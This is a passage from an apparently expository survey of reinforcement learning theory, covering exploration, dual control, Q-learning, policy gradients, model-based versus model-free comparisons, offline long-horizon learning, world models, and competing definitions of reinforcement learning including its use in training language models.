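For thirty days, this is about 218ε. The policy that is best under the fitted table loses at most twice as much, so ε must be below 0.0023 to guarantee a loss of at most one day outside the safe range. As with copying an expert, the bound grows with the square of the horizon, because an early error can affect every later day.

The proof also shows that errors matter only in the states that a policy visits. A clinic therefore doesn't need accurate estimates for states that no good policy reaches, but it can find out which states those are only by acting.

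### Optimism

Adding random noise to the actions is enough for linear systems, but it can fail badly in finite problems. Suppose a corridor has twenty rooms, and in each room one of two actions leads to the next room and the other leads back to the start. The only reward is at the end. A learner that acts at random gets through in twenty steps with probability 2⁻²⁰, about once in a million runs. Linear systems avoid this problem because, as Dean and colleagues note, a learner can discover the dynamics from anywhere in the state space, whereas trying an action in one room of the corridor gives no information about the other rooms.

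A better rule is optimism, which means acting as if every uncertain quantity had the most favourable value the data allow. In the corridor, an optimistic learner assumes that any untried action leads to the reward. It goes to the last room it knows how to reach and tries something new there. It can make at most one wrong choice per room, so it gets the reward by the twenty-first run at the latest.

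When outcomes are random, the learner uses confidence intervals. Suppose a clinic has given one dose to 200 patients at an average cost of 0.30, and another to 20 patients at an average cost of 0.35. Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% lower limits of 0.21 and 0.08, so an optimistic learner chooses the second dose because its lower limit is smaller. The clinic gains if that dose is good, and otherwise the extra data narrow the interval until the clinic stops using it.

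Over many steps, the learner subtracts a bonus for uncertainty from the estimated cost of each state and action, then computes an optimistic cost by dynamic programming. The recursion carries the bonus backwards, so it also lowers the estimated cost of states that lead to poorly explored regions. Since the optimistic cost is at most the true optimal cost, the regret in each run is at most the gap between the optimistic cost and the cost actually incurred. By the reasoning of the simulation lemma, that gap is at most the sum of the uncertainties along the path the learner took. The uncertainty about a state-action pair shrinks like 1/√n after n visits, and 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is at most 2√n, so the total regret grows only like the square root of the number of runs.

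With S states, A actions, T steps per run and K runs, the best possible worst-case regret is of order √(SAT³K), up to logarithmic factors, when the transition probabilities may differ from step to step. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies this bound for every number of runs. In the first SAT runs, the worst-case regret is proportional to the largest possible loss. For the clinic, SAT is 10 × 5 × 30 = 1,500 patients. Ignoring constants, the average loss falls to one day per patient only after about 1.35 million patients. These figures apply to the hardest problems of this size, and a real clinic would know a great deal about insulin before the first patient arrived.

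### Does a longer horizon make learning harder?

The factor T³ suggests that long problems are much harder to learn. Part of it arises because losses can add up over more steps, as two months allow twice as many bad days as one. To separate this effect from the difficulty of learning, theorists scale the rewards so that the total over a run always lies between 0 and 1.

Jiang and Agarwal conjectured in 2018 that the number of runs needed would still grow polynomially with the horizon. Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, disproved this for finite problems with the same transition probabilities at every step, where the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the horizon.

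A counting argument makes this plausible. With ten states and five actions, there are 5^(10T) policies over T steps, so the logarithm of their number is proportional to T. But a learner needs to consider only policies that are optimal for some model, and a model consists of only 500 probabilities. By the simulation lemma, it is enough to consider models whose probabilities are rounded to a grid with spacing proportional to a power of 1/T, so the logarithm of the number of models grows only like 500 × ln T. The amount of data needed depends on that logarithm, as it did for the million candidate rules in static prediction. The proof uses a procedure that evaluates every policy in a set of policies built this way, so it establishes how much data learning takes but does not give a practical algorithm.

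The result still depends on the number of states, which is usually too large for a table. Suppose that each pair of state and action has d known features, and that the value of the best policy is a weighted sum of them. A learner then has only d weights to find, so the amount of data it needs might depend on d instead of the number of states.

A value function that is nearly linear in known features can still be slow to learn. Consider a tree in which each step offers two branches. After twenty steps there are about a million leaves. One leaf has a reward of 1 and the rest have none. Give each leaf a vector of 6,000 numbers with length 1 as its features. A million such vectors can be chosen so that the overlap (inner product) between any two is below 0.1. If the weights equal the features of the rewarded leaf, the weighted sum of features is 1 at that leaf and within 0.1 of 0 at all others.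 The value function is therefore linear to within 0.1, but trying one leaf reveals almost nothing about the rest, and the learner may have to try most of them.

In this example the value function is only approximately linear. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári proved in 2021 that the difficulty remains when the optimal value function is exactly linear in the features, even if the learner has a simulator it can query in any state. The number of queries needed can grow exponentially with the horizon or the number of features, whichever is smaller. Learning becomes tractable under the stronger assumption that the transition probabilities are linear in the features.

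### Dual control

Optimism and added noise are rules of thumb for exploring, though theorists can prove good rates for them. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described the exact solution in 1960 and called it dual control. The decision maker treats the unknown parameters as hidden parts of the state. She then applies dynamic programming jointly to the visible state and her belief about the parameters, so she needs no separate rule for exploration.

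Suppose that in the running example b is either +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its average is zero, so a controller that uses the average model never acts and never learns the sign of b, and the state grows without limit. At x = 0, an action of 2 moves the next state to around +2 or −2, and the sign of that state reveals the sign of b with probability 98%. The action adds 4 to the total cost, and the displacement adds about 8 more even if the controller then knows the sign. A dual controller compares the cost of testing, for every size of test action, with the cost of waiting.

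The difficulty is the size of the combined state. If only a is unknown and the noise is normal, the decision maker must track the present state, the time and two running sums, of x(t)² and of x(t) × (x(t+1) − u(t)). If b is also unknown, she must track five sums. For a drone with twelve state variables and four inputs, she must track 328 sums, which is too many to cover with a grid.

Carruth, Eggl and colleagues (2024), in *Almost Optimal Agnostic Control of Unknown Linear Dynamics*, solved a case with one unknown parameter, a. Their system is dq = (aq + u)dt + dW, where q is a particle's position, u is the control and W is random noise, with cost q² + u². They aim for the lowest possible cost over a fixed time, because rates for long time horizons are of little use to a pilot who has to land a plane that has just lost a wing.

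If the decision maker has a prior distribution for a over a bounded range, the optimal action depends only on the position q, the time and the continuous versions of the two sums. A Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation in these four variables gives the optimal cost-to-go, and the optimal action is minus half that cost's derivative with respect to q. The optimality proof assumes that the equation has a sufficiently smooth solution. Numerical simulations support this assumption, but nobody has proved it.

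Carruth and colleagues also treat a decision maker who has no prior and wants the lowest worst-case regret over the range. The best strategy is then the optimal one for a particular prior that allows only finitely many values of a, and its regret is the same at each of those values. If a can be any real number, they construct strategies that come as close as desired to the lowest worst-case regret, again under an assumption about the equation.

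They have no such solution when the effect of the action is unknown. They consider dq = au dt + dW, where a is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and conjecture that no strategy is optimal because a harder and shorter push is always better. A push of size u for a time h costs u²h and moves the particle by uh, while the noise over that time has standard deviation √h. The signal is therefore u√h times the noise. If the cost u²h stays at 4, the signal is always twice the noise, but the particle moves by only 2√h, which shrinks towards zero as the push gets shorter.

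## Learning methods as approximate dynamic programming

The owner of the good-or-worn machine could compute her best policy because she knew how often a good machine wears out. If she did not know this, she would have to use observations in place of whatever she could not compute. Learning methods differ mainly in which part of dynamic programming they replace with observations.

| Family | What it learns from data | How it chooses actions |
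|---|---|---|
| model-based | the dynamics | plans with the learned dynamics |
| value-based | the value of states or actions | takes the action with the highest estimated value |
| policy search | the parameters of a policy | follows the policy |
| actor-critic | a policy and its values | follows the policy, which it adjusts using the values |

Researchers use the term "model-free" for every family except the first. Recht (2018) points out in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* that the term usually means only "no model of the state transitions". A model-free method still assumes a form for the value function or the policy, which is also a modelling assumption.

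A model-based learner fits the dynamics and then usually plans by certainty equivalence. Fitting the dynamics makes thorough use of each observation. Recht notes that for a drone with twelve state variables, every recorded step provides twelve equations for fitting the dynamics but only one for fitting a value function.

### Learning values from transitions

Suppose the owner follows a fixed policy and wants its value. The exact calculation needs the average of V(x′) over all possible next states. She observes just one next state, but its value is an unbiased sample of that average. Temporal-difference learning moves the old estimate a fraction η of the way towards the sample:

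V(x) ← V(x) + η [r + γ V(x′) − V(x)]

The bracket is the temporal-difference error, the amount by which the reward and the next state turned out better than expected.

To find the best policy, she also needs to compare actions. Knowing V is not enough for this, because she would need the dynamics to work out where each action leads. Q-learning therefore estimates the action values Q(x, u):

Q(x, u) ← Q(x, u) + η [r + γ × (max over u′ of Q(x′, u′)) − Q(x, u)]

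Start with all estimates at zero, η = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and let the owner make three observations.

| What happens | Target | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| She runs a good machine, earns 10, and it wears out | 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10 | Q(good, run) = 5 |
| She repairs the worn machine for 2 | −2 + 0.9 × 5 = 2.5 | Q(worn, repair) = 1.25 |
| She runs the good machine, earns 10, and it stays good | 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5 | Q(good, run) = 9.75 |

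The true values are 62.8 and 54.5. A model-based owner with the same three observations would estimate the probability of wear at one half, which happens to be right. Planning with the actions she has tried would then give her both values exactly. Q-learning reaches the same values if she replays the observations many times with a shrinking η. In a table this small, the two approaches differ mostly in how much computation they do per observation.

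The step size has to shrink because the targets are noisy. Even when every estimate is exact, the target for running a good machine is 66.5 if the machine stays good and 59.0 if it wears out. With η = 0.5, each observation moves a correct estimate by 1.9, which is more than the 1.4 difference in value between repairing and running a worn machine. In a finite problem, Q-learning converges to the exact values if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and the learner keeps trying every action in every state. Any policy that keeps trying them all can generate the data, because the target always uses the estimated value of the best next action.

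### Credit for delayed outcomes

A reward often depends on actions taken long before it, and one-step updates take many runs to carry its value back to them. In the corridor of twenty rooms with a reward of 1 at the end, the first successful run changes only the estimate for the last room. The second also changes the estimate for the room before it, and each later success reaches one room further back, so the first room's estimate doesn't change until the twentieth success. With η = 0.5 and no discounting, that estimate is then about one millionth.

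The learner can instead use an n-step return, which adds up n observed rewards before it turns to an estimate:

r(t) + γ r(t+1) + … + γⁿ⁻¹ r(t+n−1) + γⁿ × (max over u′ of Q(x(t+n), u′))

With n = 20, one success gives credit to every room. But the return now contains the randomness of twenty steps and reflects the actions the learner took along the way, including any bad ones.

### Targets built from estimates

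In approximate dynamic programming, the training target contains the learner's own estimates, so an error in one state spreads to the states that lead to it, whereas the targets in supervised learning stay fixed during training.

Taking the maximum over actions makes some of these errors systematic. Suppose two actions are equally good in every state, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The larger of the two estimates is too high by 0.56 on average. Updates carry this excess back to earlier states, where the maximum adds more, and with γ = 0.9 the values end up about 5.6 too high. Double Q-learning reduces the bias by keeping two sets of estimates, choosing the action with one and reading its value from the other. Many programs also compute targets from a slowly changing copy of the estimates, so that the target does not jump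 with every update.

With a table, these errors stay bounded because the Bellman update is a contraction. With an approximate value function, they can grow without limit. For example, suppose two states always have zero reward, and a single weight w represents their values as w and 2w. The correct weight is zero. An update from the first state to the second, with η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, changes w to w + 0.1 × (1.8w − w) = 1.08w. The update moves the first state's value towards the second's, but it also moves the second's further from zero because both depend on w. Repeating the update 100 times multiplies w by about 2,200.

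If the run ends after the second state, an update there multiplies w by 0.6. A learner that follows its own policy makes both updates equally often, so w shrinks to zero. If the learner instead trains on a fixed record in which the first transition appears seven times as often as the second, w diverges. The risk of divergence therefore comes from combining approximate values, targets built from estimates, and data from a different policy. Neural networks give approximate values, and Recht warns that Q-learning may not converge with them.

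### Searching over policies directly

Policy gradient methods avoid the Bellman equation. They use a policy that chooses actions at random, with probabilities π(u | x) that depend on parameters θ, and adjust θ to increase the expected total reward. Let τ stand for a whole run, R(τ) for its total reward and p(τ) for its probability under the policy. The expected reward is the sum of p(τ)R(τ) over all runs. Since the slope of p equals p times the slope of ln p,

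slope of the expected reward = E[ R(τ) × slope of ln p(τ) ]

The logarithm turns the probability of a run into a sum:

ln p(τ) = ln p(x(0)) + Σ ln P(x(t+1) | x(t), u(t)) + Σ ln π(u(t) | x(t))

Only the last sum depends on θ, so

slope of the expected reward = E[ R(τ) × Σ slope of ln π(u(t) | x(t)) ]

The slope of ln π is called the score, and the learner can compute it because it chose the policy. The dynamics drop out of the formula, as they did in importance weighting, so the learner only has to run the system and add up rewards. Backpropagating costates through the running example, by contrast, required knowing the coefficient 1.2. The basic algorithm, REINFORCE, runs the policy, multiplies the total reward by the summed scores, and moves θ in that direction.

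For example, suppose the owner flips a fair coin whenever the machine is worn, and otherwise acts optimally. Repairing is worth 54.5 and running is worth 53.0. The score for the probability of repairing is 2 when she repairs and −2 when she runs, so each flip gives her a slope estimate of either 109 or −106. These estimates average to the correct slope of 1.4, but she would need thousands of flips to see that it is positive.

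Subtracting a baseline can greatly reduce the variance of the estimates. If she subtracts the average value, 53.8, from each outcome, both estimates become 1.4. This introduces no bias, because the expected score is always zero. Conversely, Recht notes that subtracting a million from every reward makes the algorithm about a million times slower, though it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

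The variance also grows with the horizon, because every score is multiplied by the rewards of the whole run. In the running example with gain 0.5 and action noise of variance 0.25, estimating the slope of the total cost to within 10% takes more than 30,000 runs of 100 steps, and this number grows in proportion to run length. Subtracting the average cost reduces the number of runs needed to a few thousand.

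*The Policy of Truth* (Recht, 2018), a blog post, describes policy gradient as "random search dressed up in mathematical symbols and lingo". Plain random search perturbs the policy's parameters instead of its actions, compares the total reward of the perturbed policies, and moves towards the better one. It adds noise to each parameter once per run, while policy gradient adds noise to every action at every step. Random search is therefore more attractive when the policy has few parameters and the runs are long.

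### Actors and critics

An actor-critic method learns a baseline while it trains the policy. The critic estimates the values of the current policy by temporal differences, and the actor adjusts the policy in proportion to the temporal-difference error after each action. In the machine example, if the critic has learned the right values, running a worn machine produces an error of 4 + 0.9 × 54.5 − 54.5 = −1.4, so the actor makes running a worn machine less likely.

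Vernade and colleagues describe this as approximate policy iteration. The critic evaluates the policy and the actor improves it, but the actor updates before the critic has finished, and it takes a small step instead of switching to the best action. So the proof that exact policy iteration never makes a policy worse no longer applies. Using a critic also lowers the variance of the slope estimate, but biases it when the critic is inaccurate. In their demonstration, such a method learns to make a simulated two-legged robot run as fast as possible without a reference motion to follow.

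### Comparisons on a problem with a known answer

For a linear system with quadratic costs, the Riccati equation gives the exact optimum, so we can measure how far a learning method falls short. Recht compared the families of learning methods on two such problems. He restricted the policy search methods to fixed linear gains, a class that contains the optimum for long horizons.

In the easier problem, the controller has to move a unit mass one metre to its target without using much force. The learner gets ten-step runs with little noise. A single run with random forces was enough to estimate the dynamics to three digits, and the resulting controller was nearly optimal. Least-squares policy iteration, a value-based method, performed equally well. Policy gradient needed thousands of times as many samples, even with a baseline and Adam, an adaptive step-size rule.

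That result already includes a correction to *An Outsider's Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, the series of posts behind the survey, where policy gradient had looked worse. A reader, Pavel Christof, wrote that Adam would improve policy gradient a lot, and Recht (2018) tried this and agreed in *Updates on Policy Gradients*. The gap is still large, but such comparisons depend on tuning.

The harder problem models data-centre cooling. Three heat sources warm themselves and one another, and without cooling the temperatures grow by up to 2.4% per step. The objective penalises cooling heavily, so if the estimated model wrongly treats a source as stable, the resulting controller will hardly cool it. As in the simulations by Dean and colleagues, certainty equivalence often failed to stabilise the system, and robust control did so far more reliably. The model-free methods performed far worse even with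 ten times the data. Least-squares policy iteration now did worse than random search, probably because it needs a stabilising controller in every round and a carefully chosen discount factor.

*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) used the same cooling problem as a benchmark. According to Recht, one of its authors, random search over linear policies also matched the best published results on a standard set of simulated walking robots. This result reflects the benchmark as much as the method. Of 100 training runs on the humanoid robot with the same settings but different random numbers, almost a quarter progressed slowly.

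The certainty equivalence results in the previous section settled two questions that Recht left open. They established when a controller designed as if its fitted model were exact is guaranteed to stabilise the true system, and they showed that an efficient algorithm can achieve the best possible regret up to logarithmic factors. *Rate-matching the regret lower-bound in the linear quadratic regulator with unknown dynamics* (2022) removed those factors.

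### How large the gap is

Recht's experiments covered two systems. Tu and Recht (2018) proved in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* that a gap exists in the limit of plentiful data.

They first compared two ways of estimating the value of a fixed linear policy from one long run. One fits the dynamics and computes the value from them, and the other fits the value function directly by temporal differences. The model-based estimate always has the smaller error, and in one family of systems its squared error is smaller by a factor of n, the number of state variables. In the running example, which has only one state variable, estimating the coefficient p = 1.95 under the optimal gain with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 300 steps with a fitted model and about 1,700 with temporal differences, even if the temporal-difference method is given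 the true average cost.

They then compared the costs of the learned policies in a family of stable systems where actions add nothing to the cost and the best action cancels the predictable part of the next state. The learner gets N runs of T steps. With n state variables and m inputs, the excess costs have the following orders. The last column ignores constants and takes n = 12, m = 4 and T = 100.

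| Method | Excess cost | Compared with a fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | nm/N | 1 |
| Policy gradient, no useful baseline | T²mn³/N | 1.4 million |
| Policy gradient, exact value function as baseline | Tmn²/N | 1,200 |
| Policy gradient, exact advantages | m²n/N | 4 |

The advantage Q(x, u) − V(x) is the gain from taking action u over the policy's average. In the table, exact advantages remove policy gradient's dependence on the horizon, which shows how much of its difficulty comes from variance. A real learner has to estimate the advantages, and Tu and Recht did not count the samples needed for this. They also proved that no method that explores with noisy linear policies can improve on order nm/N for this family of problems when the system has many more state variables than inputs.

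The family is narrow, and its dynamics have few parameters compared with, say, the number of pixels in a camera image. The gap is also smaller in problems with finitely many states. When Tu and Recht wrote, the best model-free regret bound for these problems exceeded the model-based one only by a factor that depended on the horizon. Zihan Zhang, Yuan Zhou and Xiangyang Ji removed that factor for long learning periods in 2020.

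### Why policy gradient still finds the best gain

Besides making slow progress, policy gradient might get stuck at a poor policy. With three or more state variables, the cost of a linear policy is not a convex function of its gains, because two gain matrices can each stabilise a system while their average does not. Gradient descent on a nonconvex function can get stuck in general, but Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018) proved in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* that this does not happen for the linear quadratic regulator.

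In the running example, let p be the value coefficient of the policy u = −kx, so that its cost from state x, leaving out the noise, is px². The slope of the cost with respect to k is

2 × [(1 + p)k − 1.2p] × (expected sum of squared states)

The sum of squares is positive, so the slope is zero only when k = 1.2p/(1 + p). Such a gain is the best response to its own value function, so policy iteration stops there, and every flat point is therefore optimal. With several variables, the argument requires that starting states or disturbances reach every direction, since otherwise the slope gives no information about the directions the system never visits. Fazel and colleagues also proved gradient domination, meaning the excess cost is at most a constant times the squared length of the slope, so a small slope guarantees a nearly optimal policy.

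The cost becomes infinite at the edge of the range of stabilising gains, so no single step size is safe everywhere. With k = 0.5, the slope of the average cost is −4.8, and a step of 0.05 times the slope moves k to 0.74, close to the best gain of 0.794. With k = 0.25, the slope is −207, and the same rule moves k to 10.6, far outside that range. The learner must also start from a gain that stabilises the system, because otherwise there is no finite cost to improve.

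Dividing the slope by the sum of squared states gives the natural policy gradient, for which Fazel and colleagues prove a faster convergence rate. Also dividing by 1 + p, with the right step size, gives exact policy iteration. Starting from k = 0.25, this produces successive gains of 1.10, 0.83 and 0.794, all within the stable range.

Fazel and colleagues considered an infinite horizon with randomness only in the starting state. *Policy Gradient Methods for the Noisy Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2020) covers a finite horizon with noise at every step, and *Policy Gradient Converges to the Globally Optimal Policy for Nearly Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2023) extends the convergence guarantee to slightly nonlinear systems. No comparable guarantee exists for a neural network controlling a strongly nonlinear system.

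### Long horizons and fixed data

The length of the horizon causes further difficulty in larger problems, where neural networks replace a few gains. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) studied this in offline reinforcement learning, where the learner gets a fixed record and cannot experiment. To test whether more data alone would solve hard tasks, they generated up to a billion transitions for each of four simulated robot tasks, about a thousand times the usual amount. In one task, a robot arm has to solve a puzzle by pressing buttons that also switch their neighbours. The learners saw the full state, and the records covered the tasks well.

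None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks. On the puzzle with twenty buttons, the success rates over five test goals were:

| Transitions in the record | One-step targets | 25-step targets | Subgoals and 25-step values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 million | 19% | 40% | 95% |
| 100 million | 19% | 71% | 96% |
| 1 billion | 16% | 71% | 96% |

The one-step method reached the easiest of the five goals most of the time and never reached the others, however much data it had. Longer training, changes to the step size, and networks up to 35 times larger did not fix this. The 25-step method differs only in its targets, so the comparison isolates the effect of the horizon well. At one million transitions, shortening the horizon made results worse, though Park and colleagues had tuned every method on the largest dataset.

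To find the cause, they built a combination lock, which works like the corridor of twenty rooms but has up to 4,096 states. One-step and 64-step learners ended training with similar temporal-difference errors, but the one-step learner's value estimates were much further from the true values, and the gap grew with distance from the goal. Accumulating errors would produce this pattern. If every update leaves a bias of 0.01 in the same direction, the biases add up to about 41 over a chain of 4,096 one-step updates, but only 0.64 over 64 updates of 64 steps each.

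The method in the last column, SHARSA, also shortens the horizon of the policy. A high-level policy, trained to imitate the recorded data, proposes 32 subgoals about 25 steps ahead, and a value function is used to pick the best one. A low-level policy imitates the actions that led to such subgoals in the data. This helped most in a task with eight cubes to rearrange, where methods without subgoals never succeeded and no method had a success rate above 36%.

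Shortening the horizon can also lose information that no amount of data restores, as *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows for simple deterministic problems. Suppose a robot at a fork can turn left for a guaranteed reward of 6, or right into a room with two doors, one worth 10 and the other worth nothing. If the recorded robot chose doors at random, the two-step returns for turning right average 5, so a learner using them turns left. One-step Q-learning would value the right turn at 10, because it takes the maximum over the doors. SHARSA also relies on the recorded behavior being nearly optimal over short stretches. Scripted robots that pick up one cube at a time meet that condition reasonably well, but recordings of people's clumsy attempts may not.

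Park and colleagues do not think the problem is fundamental, because of the theoretical results on long horizons in finite problems. But nobody has yet turned those results into a method that works at this scale.

### Learned world models

Park and colleagues tested only model-free methods and suggested model-based learning as one way to keep errors from accumulating in the values. The model, which researchers call a world model, is a neural network that predicts the next state, often in a compressed form learned from camera images. The best-known example is Dreamer, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) described in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. Dreamer learns a world model from experience and trains an actor and a critic on short runs that the model predicts. With the same settings for every task, it handled more than 150 tasks, and it learned to collect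 diamonds in the game Minecraft without human demonstrations.

Dreamer uses short predicted runs because a model's errors compound too. If the running example's coefficient is 1.2 and the model uses 1.25, a prediction without control is 23% too large after five steps and 126% too large after twenty. The critic estimates the value of everything after the predicted run, so a longer run makes the critic's errors matter less and the model's errors matter more. Recht described this trade-off in 2018 for controllers that replan at every step, and wrote that it was not at all obvious whether the model or the value function needed to be more accurate.

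## Broad and narrow meanings of reinforcement learning

Researchers call Q-learning, random search and Dreamer reinforcement learning, though the algorithms have little in common. They also use the name for the problem these methods address, and some reserve it for learning by trying things and scoring the results. A method can therefore count as reinforcement learning under one definition but not another.

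### Five definitions

The broadest definition of reinforcement learning, from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard introductory textbook, is learning what to do in each situation "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". This requires a decision maker, a choice of actions and a number to maximise. It does not specify whether the model is known, whether rewards come immediately or much later, or which learning algorithm is used.

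Recht narrows reinforcement learning to using "past data to enhance the future manipulation of a dynamical system". This requires a system whose state responds to the learner's actions, and the learner must rely on data about that system. He restates the definition as optimal control with unknown dynamics, which adds an objective to optimise. It applies whether or not the learner also has to discover the reward function.

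Hardt and Recht call the broad area "sequential decision making" and use "reinforcement learning" for solving sequential decision problems when the dynamics are unknown. Machine-learning researchers commonly use "reinforcement learning" for any use of statistical tools to direct actions over time, but Hardt and Recht object that this "blanket term" tends to lead people towards particular techniques. Their textbook first explains how to solve these problems with a known model, then covers reinforcement learning in a separate chapter. They concede that the term may also refer to a body of work in artificial intelligence, to the community that applies a certain set of tools, or to data-driven dynamic programming.

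Bertsekas uses "reinforcement learning" as another name for approximate dynamic programming. His book starts with exact dynamic programming and then covers approximations for problems too large to solve exactly. Because his definition depends on the size of the problem, it includes games whose rules are perfectly known but whose value functions nobody can compute.

A fourth definition is based on the feedback the learner receives. In supervised learning, the learner gets the right answer, whereas in reinforcement learning it gets only a score for its own answer. Hiding the answers and returning scores turns a supervised problem into one of this kind, but it discards information. If there are 50,000 possible words and the learner finds out only whether each guess is right, it needs about 25,000 guesses on average to find the correct word, which a label would have provided immediately.

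The narrowest definition goes back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which holds that an animal tends to repeat actions that had satisfying results. An algorithm based on this idea tries something, receives a score, and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. It needs no state, value function or sequence of decisions. *Getting the hang of policy gradients by reframing optimization as RL* turns a general optimisation problem into a "stateless RL problem" in this way.

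To find the z that maximises −(z − 3)², for example, a program can draw z from a normal distribution with mean m and variance 1, then move m in proportion to −(z − 3)² times (z − m). The average move is proportional to −2(m − 3), so m drifts towards 3. Few control engineers would consider this a control problem, but random search has an old connection to control. According to Hardt and Recht, Rastrigin, who was probably the first to propose random search, developed it to balance an inverted pendulum.

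### Where the definitions disagree

An actor-critic program that learns to make a robot walk without a model of the robot's body meets all five definitions, which may be why people can use the term for years without noticing that the definitions conflict in other cases.

| Case | Maximises reward | Unknown system, learned from data | Approximate dynamic programming | Scores instead of right answers | Trial and score |
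|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration on a known model | yes, as a problem | no | no, it is exact | no | no |
| AlphaZero | yes | no, it has the rules | yes | partly | partly |
| Contextual bandit | yes, one step at a time | rewards only | trivially | yes | some methods |
| Model predictive control with a fitted model | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Imitation of an expert | no | depends on the wording | no | no | no |
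| Adaptive autopilot | if it minimises a cost | yes | rarely | no | no |
| Language model scored on whole answers | yes | no | rarely | yes | yes |

Value iteration counts as reinforcement learning in the broadest sense only if the term refers to a type of problem. Sutton and Barto teach dynamic programming as a way to solve such problems, but a program that runs it on a known model does not learn from experience.

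AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The title of the article on its chess and shogi results, which Vernade and colleagues cite, calls the method "a general reinforcement learning algorithm". But the program is given the rules, so it doesn't have to learn the dynamics. Its neural network learns to predict the result of a game, which is learning from evaluation. The network also learns to choose the moves favored by the program's own look-ahead search, which resembles copying an expert.

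Hardt and Recht use the term "reinforcement learning" more broadly than they define it. They call the bandit one of the simplest reinforcement learning problems, although it has "no state whatsoever" and therefore no unknown dynamics. They also point out that the most common bandit methods, which predict the reward of each action and pick the action with the highest prediction, are so widespread that most people who use them never mention bandits.

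Model predictive control with a fitted model is a central case for Recht, but it falls outside both score-based definitions. After each action, the learner observes the next state, which is the quantity its model predicts, so fitting the model is ordinary supervised learning. The planner already has the cost function. An adaptive autopilot also gets more than a score when it compares the aircraft's response with a reference, because the sign of the error shows which way to correct.

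Imitation learning meets only one part of Recht's definition. It uses past data, the recorded actions of an expert, to improve the future control of a system. But the learned policy is trained only to match the expert, so it doesn't solve an optimal control problem. Researchers who disagree about whether imitation is reinforcement learning may well agree on all the facts about imitation and differ only on the definition.

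### The reward hypothesis

Definitions of reinforcement learning as maximising reward rely on the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by a goal amounts to maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal" (quoted in Interconnects' *Clarifying RL*). If the hypothesis is false, even the broadest definition excludes some purposeful behaviour.

One difficulty is that some goals cannot be expressed as a reward on a given set of states. Suppose a patient takes a medicine every morning and evening, in brand A or brand B. Either brand works, but mixing them on the same day does harm. If the reward for each dose depends only on the time of day and the brand, the total for AA plus the total for BB equals the total for AB plus the total for BA, because both sums contain the same four rewards. So AA and BB cannot both score higher than AB and BA, and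 no such reward expresses the goal. Letting the evening state record the morning's brand solves the problem, so a defender of the reward hypothesis can fairly reply that the original state was incomplete.

A harder case is a clinic that has one dose left for two equally ill patients and would rather toss a coin than pick one of them. If reward depends only on who receives the dose, expected reward cannot represent this preference, because the coin toss earns the average of two equal rewards, which is the same as either. A defender of the reward hypothesis can treat the way the clinic decided as part of the outcome and reward that too. But if reward may depend on anything, including the procedure that chose the action, the hypothesis excludes very little and becomes closer to a bookkeeping convention.

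*Clarifying RL* calls the hypothesis "very innately wrong" but then decides that "impractical" is the better objection. A designer has to translate an imagined behaviour into one number, which is especially hard when there are several aims. The post recommends treating every reward function as a slightly incorrect description of what its designer wanted. The division into agent and environment can also be unclear. On a social network, the ranking algorithm may be the agent acting on its users, or a user may be the agent acting on the application to get something from it.

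In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) describe three habits of thought that have shaped the field: the reward hypothesis, a focus on modelling environments rather than agents, and the treatment of learning as finding the solution to a task rather than as adaptation. The third bears directly on how reinforcement learning is defined. If the goal is an optimal policy, learning ends when the learner finds one, whereas an autopilot on an aircraft whose weight and condition keep changing never finishes learning. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)* (2026), a summary of a talk, reports that Abel compared "agency" today to "computation" before Alan Turing, a word in common use that had no precise definition.

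The term "reinforcement learning" is also often used for a stronger claim. *Reward is Enough*, by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Rich Sutton, proposes that maximising reward is sufficient to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence, such as perception, language and planning. The traditional approach instead gives each ability its own goal, such as recognising objects. Course slides on the paper suggest "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a possibly better title, which keeps the argument without committing to a reward that is a single number.

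Even if the reward hypothesis is true, this claim could be of little practical use, because it doesn't indicate how much experience a learner would need. Language models offer some evidence on that. In 2016 the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared machine learning to a cake, where prediction from unlabelled data is the cake itself, supervised learning is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry. *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture accompanying a book on training language models, finds that the comparison fits these models well. Most of their training consists of predicting text from the internet, and reinforcement learning comes last.

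### Is a written answer one decision or many?

That last stage has two main forms. In the first, described in Lambert's *RLHF Book* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback), the language model answers a set of prompts, a reward model scores the answers, and an optimiser changes the language model's parameters to raise the scores. The reward model is a second network, which developers usually train beforehand on human preferences. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* calls this two-stage arrangement odd from first principles, since passing the preferences through a model can only lose information. In the other form, a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing the result of a calculation with the known solution.

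There is a strong case for calling this kind of language model training a contextual bandit. The prompt is the context, the whole answer is the action, and the score arrives once, at the end. The next prompt does not depend on the last answer. The model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each token is treated as an action, the state is the text so far, and the next state is that text with the new token added. The only randomness comes from the model's own choices. As in any system without disturbances, a plan can then do as well as a policy. For each prompt, some fixed string of tokens scores at least as high as any rule for choosing tokens one by one.

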